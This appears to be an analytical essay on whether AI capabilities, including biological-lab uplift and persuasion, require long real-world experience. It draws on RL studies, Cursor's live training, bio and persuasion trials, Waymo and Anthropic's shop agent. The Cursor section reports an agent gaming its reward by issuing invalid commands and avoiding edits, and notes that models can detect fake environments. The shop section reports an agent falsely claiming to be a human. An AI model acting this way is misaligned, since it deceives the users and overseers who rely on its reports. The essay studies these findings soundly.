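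*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers yes to the question in Yue and colleagues' title, for training that follows a curriculum. A curriculum usually starts with easier tasks and moves on to harder ones. This could help when the harder tasks are too difficult to learn from at first. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right half the time. It solves a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. But it solves a 5-step problem 3% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on short problems raises its success at each step to 90%, it will solve 12% of the 20-step problems and can then practise on those directly.

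This example also shows why it is hard to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable one. The model could already solve the long problem in principle, but waiting for the millionth attempt would have been impractical. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with astronomically many attempts even random typing would produce a solution, so their measure is only meaningful for a practical number of attempts. The problems they tested were also short, with one final answer, whereas an agent may have to get 50 steps right in a row. At 50% per step it would succeed about once in a quadrillion attempts, and at 99% it would succeed 61% of the time, which is a new ability for someone who wants the task done.

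Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models after limited practice, including a coding model that had practised on about 12,000 problems. They suggest that longer training, better exploration, and tasks in which the model acts repeatedly and sees the results could lead to new abilities. Developers have since moved toward such training for agents, so the 2025 results are a weak guide to what practice does for the largest models of 2026.

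Either explanation is a problem for the view that such skills require long use in the real world, because the models did not have to be deployed to gain them. If Yue and colleagues are right, the models already had the reasoning ability after learning from text, which counts against Claim 1 for mathematics and coding. Their critics argue that practice on constructed tasks added the ability, which would count against Claim 2.

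### Learning from experience

Learning by doing also has defenders who expect it to make AI far more capable. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems will soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions. David Silver helped create AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes a talk in which Sutton presented the idea.

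They think imitation has nearly reached its limit in mathematics, coding and science, partly because useful human text is running out. They also argue that a system trained to copy how people think would copy people's mistakes. A system trained on ideas from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on ideas from 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People moved on from each of these views by testing it against the world.

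Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to learn continuously over months or years, with rewards based on measurable results instead of a person's opinion of an answer. For example, a health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a teaching assistant from exam results. An expert who rates answers in advance may reject a strategy that would have worked.

This supports Claim 1 for superhuman abilities but counts against it for ordinary ones. Silver and Sutton say that imitating humans is enough to reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", and a serious crime may require no more than that.

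Their support for Claim 2 is also partial. They write that programs which mastered board games and video games did not progress from closed problems with a clear score to the open-ended problems of the real world. But one of their main examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that wrote mathematical proofs and was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated another hundred million by working with software that checks each step. That software did not have to imitate anything outside itself, because a formal proof that passes the check is a real proof.

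On Claim 3, Silver and Sutton think the slowness of physical experience, as in drug trials, may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself. They say nothing similar about digital experience. They also don't expect long experience to keep people in control, because people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods. Their essay doesn't support Claim 4.

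### Training on what users do

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published two accounts of training on live use. The earlier one, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion, or ignores it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has an enormous record of which suggestions people accept.

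A simplified version of the reward gives the model 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Cursor's model gains from showing a suggestion only when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%. Cursor sends each new version to users, collects their responses and trains the model again. Each round takes one and a half to two hours.

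After this training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain came from making fewer unwanted suggestions, not from writing many more edits that people wanted. That is useful, and a model could hardly have learned it from finished code, which contains no record of what irritated the programmer.

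In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how they train Composer, Cursor's agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. Each round of training uses billions of tokens from real sessions and produces a new version in about five hours. Cursor compared versions by giving them to different users at the same time. Users with the newly trained version kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and got answers 10.3% faster.

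If the two versions differed only in the training on live use, this comparison isolates the effect of that use fairly well. The gains in quality were small, and the comparison does not show how much Composer would have improved with the same amount of extra practice on constructed tasks, or how far the gains would add up over many rounds.

Even Cursor trained mostly on constructed tasks. Jackson and colleagues call simulated coding environments the primary way to train such models and say that they have worked very well. The user is the hardest part to simulate. A simulated computer runs real programs, but a simulated user may be patient where a real one would give up, or explain things that a real one would leave out. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that the environments must resemble a user's computer as closely as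 possible because a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake one.

Live use also exposed mistakes in the training. Composer's developers at first discarded any session in which the agent issued an invalid command. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded sessions carried no penalty. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Such tricks raise the score in a simulation, but real users notice that the work isn't done.

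Cursor's experience therefore gives some support to Claim 2 for skills that depend on how people react, but much less to Claim 3. The model did learn in ordinary use, but each round took only hours, and an outsider would have had trouble following the learning because the model could change several times a day. Composer usually gets a response within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer jobs.

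### What earlier models pass on

It is harder to tell how much of a new model's ability comes from people's use of earlier models. In their description of the Tab model, Jackson and colleagues wrote that most other developers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released new models every few months. A fixed dataset can still contain conversations with an earlier model. The internet also contains a great deal of text that people wrote with AI systems, so pretraining data includes some results of earlier use. Developers also learn from users' complaints which tasks to build practice environments for, even when they train on none of the users' conversations.

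Comparing the overall scores of successive models can't separate these influences. Cursor started with someone else's published model, trained it further on code, had it practise on constructed tasks, and then specialised it with real usage. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at lower reasoning settings in a comparison of coding agents. That score reflects the combined effect of all these stages. Similarly, OpenAI attributes its September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to do what people intend), without saying how much each contributed.

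For a clean test, similar to O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, a developer would train two models in the same way but remove every record of earlier models' use from one model's training data. Cursor's comparison only added a short period of live training to a model that had already received all its other training. The small effect of that addition does not rule out a large contribution from years of accumulated records. But a new model that gained its skill from those records would have it on the day of its release, which would undermine Claim 4 even if Claim 3 is true.

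### Learning an unfamiliar game by playing it

A model can also learn during a task from the results of its actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems, designed the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 to measure this. The model plays simple two-dimensional, turn-based games without instructions. It has to try actions, work out the rules, guess the goal, and then reach it.

About 500 members of the public played the games first, and people could solve all of them. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among players who finished it. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with that baseline, so a model that finishes a game by trying everything still scores low.

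Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model at the launch in March 2026, scoring 0.50% according to the April revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with software that used memory features designed by OpenAI.

The software around a model, called a harness, determines which tools the model can use and what the model remembers between requests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, so 62.7% is the right figure to compare with the one from March.

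OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much memory matters with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness it examined deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes about them, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew beyond 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on those games.

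This improvement did not require changing the model's parameters, and the same is true of Astra's two scores. A model can learn from its own actions while it works if it keeps a usable record of what it finds out. Astra invented a compact notation for its record, listing the positions of objects, what each control did and the moves it planned. In a separate test where it could run programs, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes and later added rules for combat and the guards' patrols.

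Astra also needed little experience. With OpenAI's memory features, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when they succeeded.

This is evidence that learning by acting need not take long. Even when a system needs contact with an unfamiliar environment, a few dozen or a few hundred well-chosen actions may be enough. The evidence also fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding, on a much smaller scale, that a model can learn in training how to carry out useful experiments later.

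The scores do not show where Astra got this ability. ARC Prize has published 25 games but keeps the ones it uses for the main score private, so the model couldn't simply memorise those. Developers could have had their models practise on the public games or similar ones. If so, part of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% reflects practice with this type of puzzle, and an equally unfamiliar task of another kind might still be much harder. However, this would be constructed practice before release, so it would not support Claim 2.

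The games are also far simpler than most real situations. The same action in the same position always has the same result, and each game has a fixed goal. A wrong move uses up an action but does no lasting harm. ARC Prize says that it isn't claiming Astra can learn every skill a person can, and that the benchmark does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A program with an unknown fault is fairly similar to these games, because an agent can run it repeatedly and see what it does. But a person whom the agent is trying to deceive may become suspicious after the first mistake and stop answering.

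## Trials of laboratory help and persuasion

People learn laboratory work and persuasion largely by doing them. A new virologist works beside an experienced one, and a fundraiser gets better by talking to thousands of strangers. If language models can't supply these skills, the need for tacit knowledge gives some protection against biological attacks and manipulation. Researchers have now tested both kinds of skill with human participants.

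### The barrier in weapons programmes

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examined the large Soviet and American bioweapons programmes and smaller secret ones, such as those of Iraq and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that success depended on experienced specialists and on organisations that let them work together and learn from one another. Money, materials and written instructions did not make up for a lack of either, and secrecy made it harder to pass on skills. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime*, James Revill and Catherine Jefferson likewise argue that people can have information about such weapons without being able to use it.

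This history supports Claim 1, but it is weaker evidence about what a person could do with a language model. Someone whose experiment has just failed can ask a model about it, which they can't do with a document, though the answer may not help. State programmes also wanted reliable weapons that they could produce in quantity, which is a higher standard than a lone attacker might set.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues object that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole procedure in the right order and on time, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that no document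 describes. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

They base this distinction on roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on an experiment. But it affects what a model would have to contribute. The user does the physical lab work, so the model only has to supply what the user can't learn from a few weeks of practice.

### A written test of practical knowledge

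The Virology Capabilities Test, which appeared in 2025, contains questions about laboratory methods and what went wrong in an experiment. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. Of the 279 questions, 172 require images. Each question presents several statements, and a correct answer must identify all the true ones. With five statements there are 32 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time.

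*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts took this kind of test. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1% on virology questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

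The virologists could presumably do laboratory work even though they answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly, so a model with twice their score is not necessarily good at guiding that work. Still, the result counts against a simple version of Claim 1, because the model had learned a good deal about how to fix failing experiments without ever working in a laboratory. Virologists usually learn this from experience or from one another. Much of this knowledge is probably what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could write down but often don't.

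Zhang and colleagues then tested whether beginners could use the models' knowledge. They gave 57 people without biology training eight sets of written and computer-based tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. People with access to models were about 4.2 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. However, the models often did better alone than beginners did with them, so the beginners were not getting all the help available.

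### What happened in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

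Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together represent producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no procedures, and allowed unlimited attempts. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

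Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that models made people do worse, since one more success with a model and one fewer without would have reversed the order. But the trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit at such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. With the success rate they actually saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

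They therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. Access to language models made success at a typical task of this kind an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At that rate, someone with a 20% chance of success without a language model would have a 28% chance with one, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The data are therefore compatible with a slightly lower chance of success, no effect or a large benefit, although the estimated probability of some benefit is about 86%.

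The intermediate steps suggest that the models did help people get started. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The difference just missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended nearly every session.

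This task also produced the result hardest to reconcile with the view that hands-on skill is the barrier. Experts had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique, and how to judge cells by eye, from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits the idea that text conveys movements poorly. But anyone can watch a video, so the need for this kind of tacit knowledge gives little protection.

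### How both results can be true

An expert who writes a test question has already noticed that something is wrong, selected the relevant details and used the right terms. A beginner has to do all of this before asking the model anything, and then has to recognise a bad answer. About 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture, although most of the virology test depends on images. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, points out that many existing tests use images that scientists selected for publication, which may be clearer than what someone sees on an ordinary day in the laboratory.

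Errors also compound over a long project, as they do for a program that copies an expert. If a project depends on ten independent pieces of advice, each with an 80% chance of being right, there is about an 11% chance that all ten are right. If each has a 98% chance, that rises to about 82%. People in the trial could try again, so errors hurt them less than this calculation suggests, but moderately better advice could still change the outcome a lot.

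*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found evidence that bad advice did contribute. They reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks from a task that involved working out on a computer which supplied materials to combine, then combining them by hand. In the original analysis, 56 people with models had requested the right materials but only 12 (21%) had succeeded, which made manual skill look like the obstacle.

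However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and used them. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That is 41%, about twice the earlier figure. It may be too high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful with their hands. Even so, more than half of those who attempted the task failed at a step that involved only information, before manual skill could make any difference.

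### Later models and automated laboratories

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their trial as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, published reflections on the trial by a member of the research team. He notes that four new leading models came out during the trial. He also thinks such trials may understate what models can contribute, because people take time to learn to use them and other companies take time to build tools around them. He recommends a new trial roughly every six months.

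Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial might find a larger benefit. But better advice in a replayed conversation does not show that a beginner would get more done in the laboratory, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Other published evidence with real equipment is very limited, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* describes the earlier hands-on studies as short or as having ten participants or fewer. One of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), tested employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done this kind of work.

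Predictions are not a good substitute for a new trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 27% of people with models and 12% of those without them would complete the central tasks. Both figures were far too high. The forecasters overestimated how much models would help and what beginners could do without them.

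An automated laboratory could remove the need for skilled hands, but someone would still have to decide which experiment to run. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested an AI agent on 20 such decisions from real records in drug discovery and genomics. The agent received the records up to the moment of each decision and had to choose the next step. The researchers compared its answer with the laboratory's actual decision, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria for each task.

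The best agents, using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. This figure is rough, because there were only 20 tasks and an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge but, like Ryle's weak chess player, often failed to notice which part of it applied. A person who could supply the hint would get much more out of such a system than a beginner would, so results for beginners may be a poor guide to how much it would help experts.

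### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. AI as Normal Technology restates the prediction, applying it particularly to human teams, and especially to those with simple automated tools. The prediction follows from their view that AI can far surpass people in few real tasks, as it does in chess.

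Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with trained people in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text message with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

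The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The researchers let them choose the proposals and paid them to prepare for about eight hours, and the best could win £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The table shows how far each group moved participants' opinions compared with the control group.

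| Persuader in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues | Change in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of ordinary people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

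The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 in under a second. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and pace, it was still just as persuasive as the coached debaters, who were some of the best in the world. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

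Hackenburg and colleagues describe no special training in persuasion. They used commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and instructed them to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in an earlier experiment. The models therefore benefited from experience with real people, but through a short instruction they could use immediately. Commercial models have also had other training after pretraining, often with people's ratings of their answers, so the study doesn't show that text alone produced the skill.

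In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The firm's canvassers in the third experiment had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Much of that experience was presumably face to face, and it may have helped them less when they had to type.

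### Whether the prediction has failed

The results meet some of the prediction's terms. The debaters and canvassers were trained, and the AI's lead was large enough to count as meaningful. But only the donation experiment tests whether people will act, since opinions about policy are not actions. Giving a few pence to a children's charity costs the giver something, but many people want to give, so it is hard to call that acting against their own interest. Persuading someone to hand their savings to a fraudster would be a much clearer case.

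The humans also worked alone, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI. A team with a library of prepared paragraphs could send far more information per minute, which might remove much of the AI's advantage. So the prediction, as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, has not failed, although it looks less likely than before. If the team's tools could include a language model, the prediction would be almost impossible to test. Narayanan and Kapoor count people's mastery of AI as part of human ability, but the phrase "simple automated tools" suggests something more basic than a language model.

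The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who typically talked for 14 minutes, and few people would talk that long with a stranger who messaged them unexpectedly. These limits matter more for mass political persuasion than for fraud, since a fraudster needs only a few people to reply and the effect only has to last until they pay.

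### What text seems to convey

Models appear to have gained some skills before these trials, such as diagnosing a laboratory problem from a description and arguing with a stranger by text message. People exercise these skills in words, even when they usually learn them from experience. The comparison with riding a bicycle is misleading here because people have written down a great many laboratory problems and arguments, so a model can learn from examples even where nobody has stated the rules.

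There is less evidence that text teaches how to notice what matters when nobody has described it. The beginners in the laboratory needed this skill to ask useful questions, and the agents in LabBench needed it to choose an experiment. Practice on constructed tasks might teach it, as it may have taught Astra to explore unfamiliar games, but laboratory results take longer to obtain and are harder to simulate than game results. Text doesn't convey the feel of handling equipment, but beginners can acquire some of that in a few weeks. Everyone in the persuasion experiments was a stranger, so it is unclear how models would do against someone the listener already knows and trusts.

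In biology, Claim 1 is still plausible for a model working with a complete beginner, but the trial was too small, and the models it tested are now too old, to establish it. The persuasion experiments count more strongly against Claim 4, because the models could out-argue experts without first spending a long time learning on the job.

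## Self-driving cars and AI agents at work

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow learning is the self-driving car. In a passage of *AI Snake Oil* quoted by Understanding AI, they write that experts "underestimated the difficulty of collecting and learning from real-world interaction data". The example suits their argument because learning to drive did take a long time and happened in public. But a taxi company needs much more from a machine than a criminal does, so whether the example applies to dangerous capabilities depends on what the time was spent on.

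### Waymo's record

Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009, with a person behind the wheel. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2020 it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Waymo (2023) reported that, in their first million miles with nobody at the wheel, its cars had two collisions of the kind that human drivers would typically report to the police.

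Waymo's total had passed 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and the company put it at over 270 million by the end of June 2026. After taking about 14 years from its first tests to reach the first million, Waymo added the next 269 million in about three and a half years. By July 2026 anyone could hail a driverless Waymo in more than ten cities, and the company was preparing to remove the human specialists from its cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. It also planned to expand to London and Munich.

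Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. In the June 2026 figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on very few crashes. In the data to March 2026, Waymo counted 47 fewer serious crashes than expected, a 94% reduction. That implies about 50 for human drivers and about three for Waymo's cars, so one more crash would have raised Waymo's count by about a third.

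These figures are Waymo's own, though Quartz (2026) says that the research has been peer-reviewed and that Waymo reports its crashes to federal authorities. Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

The cars also get occasional help from remote staff, as Understanding AI points out. The staff can answer a question about a confusing scene or suggest a way round it, while the car does the driving. The system therefore doesn't have to handle every situation itself, as long as it can recognise the ones it can't handle and stop safely.

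### Why rare situations take so many miles

Ordinary driving is repetitive, so a system quickly sees enough of it. Unusual events are the difficulty. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) gives the examples of driving through snow and a box falling off a lorry, and says that AI systems need thousands of hours of such experience.

Suppose that a certain event happens at random once in ten million miles. The chance of meeting it at least once in m miles is

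1 − e^(−m/10,000,000).

The table also shows how long it would take to drive each distance at four million miles a week, a rate Waymo says its fleet had exceeded by early 2026.

| Miles driven | Chance of meeting the event | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | under 2 days |
| 10 million | 63% | 2½ weeks |
| 30 million | 95% | 7½ weeks |
| 46 million | 99% | 11½ weeks |

One encounter may not be enough to learn from. Twenty encounters would take 200 million miles on average, or about 50 weeks. Few human drivers would ever encounter the event, since a person drives roughly 850,000 miles in a lifetime, based on Waymo's comparison of 127 million miles to 150 driving lifetimes.

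Events this rare matter because there are many kinds of them. If there are a thousand kinds, each as rare as this one, a car meets one of them every 10,000 miles on average. After ten million miles, it still has not met about 370 of them, and it meets a new kind about every 27,000 miles. After 30 million miles, about 50 kinds remain, and it meets a new one about every 200,000 miles. Each further improvement therefore takes more driving than the last, which is why the early prototypes looked so close to finished.

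However, the calculation assumes that drivers can handle only the kinds of events they have already met. Most drivers brake or swerve for a falling box the first time they see one, because they know how heavy objects behave and what happens when a car hits them. A system that can also apply what it knows to unfamiliar cases may need far fewer miles than the cars of the 2010s did.

### What simulation could and could not supply

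Waymo has always relied heavily on simulation. By 2020 it had reported about 15 billion simulated miles and about 20 million on public roads, or about 750 simulated miles for each real one. The ratio doesn't show how much of the cars' skill came from simulation, because Waymo also uses simulation to test new software, and a simulated mile can be much more eventful than a real one.

Once engineers know about a rare event, they can recreate it in a simulator and vary the speed, the weather and the position of other cars thousands of times. This gives the system plenty of practice with an event the fleet has encountered once. Real driving is still useful for finding events nobody has thought of and for checking that simulated people behave like real ones.

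In Phoenix in December 2023, a truck was towing a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car misjudged where the pickup would go and hit it, and a second Waymo car hit the same pickup a few minutes later. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles by updating their software. Both cars made the same mistake because they ran the same software, which also meant that Waymo could correct the whole fleet at once.

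Later, in 2025, Waymo's cars mishandled a much more ordinary situation, repeatedly driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Austin's school district counted about 20 cases, some after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them, and the company issued another recall in December. By then the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver.

Both failures support Claim 2, that practice in simulation cannot replace the real world, but to different degrees. The badly towed pickup would have been hard to anticipate. A stopped school bus is in every American driver's handbook, so Waymo could have simulated it. That failure shows a gap in Waymo's preparation rather than a limit on what simulation can teach. But developers do leave such gaps, and this one was discovered through driving on real roads.

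### Learning to drive and proving it

Even after a system has learned to drive, a careful company may need a long time to show that it is safe.

Waymo's figures to March 2026 imply that human drivers would have about 50 serious-injury crashes over roughly 220 million miles, or one every 4.4 million miles. At that rate, an average human driver has about an 80% chance of driving one million miles without one. Waymo's first million driverless miles, which took so long to accumulate, therefore provided very little evidence about serious injuries. Even a car that never caused a serious injury would have to drive about 13 million miles before the chance of an average human driver matching its record fell below 5%.

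Deaths are even rarer, at roughly one for every 80 million miles Americans drive, so the same calculation gives about 240 million miles. The company also keeps changing the software, so some of the evidence always comes from an older version.

When Waymo opens in a new city, it has to both learn about the city and prove that its cars can drive there. It first drives with a specialist in the car, then without one but with only employees as passengers, and then opens the service to the public. In Houston it began carrying people from a waiting list in February 2026, and it had served more than 100,000 of them when it opened the service to everyone on 20 August. The cars were already driving through Houston without a driver in February because they had most of their skill before they arrived, so Waymo didn't have to repeat the eleven years that preceded its Phoenix service. A new city still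 requires maps and some local testing, and a new vehicle requires adjustment. Waymo's new Hyundai cars still had a specialist on board in July 2026.

This record supports Narayanan and Kapoor on how the first system learned. The learning took more than a decade, people could watch it happen, and it continued on the road after the cars were released. The record gives much less support to Claim 4, that a newly released system isn't immediately dangerous, because a car that arrived in Houston in 2026 had the whole fleet's skill on its first day there.

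Nobody outside Waymo can say how much of the time before 2020 went into learning to drive and how much into proving that the cars were safe, since the same miles served both purposes. The distinction still matters for how soon the technology could be used to do harm. A self-driving car that caused a serious crash every 100,000 miles would be about 44 times as dangerous as human drivers, and no responsible company would run it as a taxi. But it would complete 9,999 out of 10,000 ten-mile trips without a serious crash. Someone who wanted to move stolen goods and didn't care about the people on the road could start using self-driving cars long before Waymo could.

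### An AI shopkeeper

Companies can give software agents real work much earlier than they can let a car drive alone, because the agents' mistakes usually do less harm. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a language model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system, while people did the physical work.

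In the first phase the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it lost money. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist and sold metal cubes at a loss. For about a day it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer.

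The agent did not reliably learn from these mistakes. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. This looks like evidence for the bicycle comparison, because the agent could explain the right policy but did not follow it. It also had only its own notes to remind it of past lessons, since the full record of the shop was too long for the model to read at once.

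Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, unprofitable weeks largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It also had a customer database and a web browser, could see what each item had cost, and could collect payment before ordering. Anthropic hadn't trained any of the models to run a shop.

One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check a product's price and delivery time before quoting either to a customer. Anthropic compares such rules to an institution's memory, which helps staff avoid mistakes that others have already made. This counts against the view that practical skill can't be written down. People watched an agent fail for some weeks and turned what they saw into a few written instructions, which the next model could use immediately.

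A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

So the improvement came from better models, tools and instructions rather than from the agent's own practice. Because Anthropic changed all three at the same time, their separate effects can't be determined. Part of the improvement may also reflect an easier job, since many of the employees it served had grown tired of pressing for discounts.

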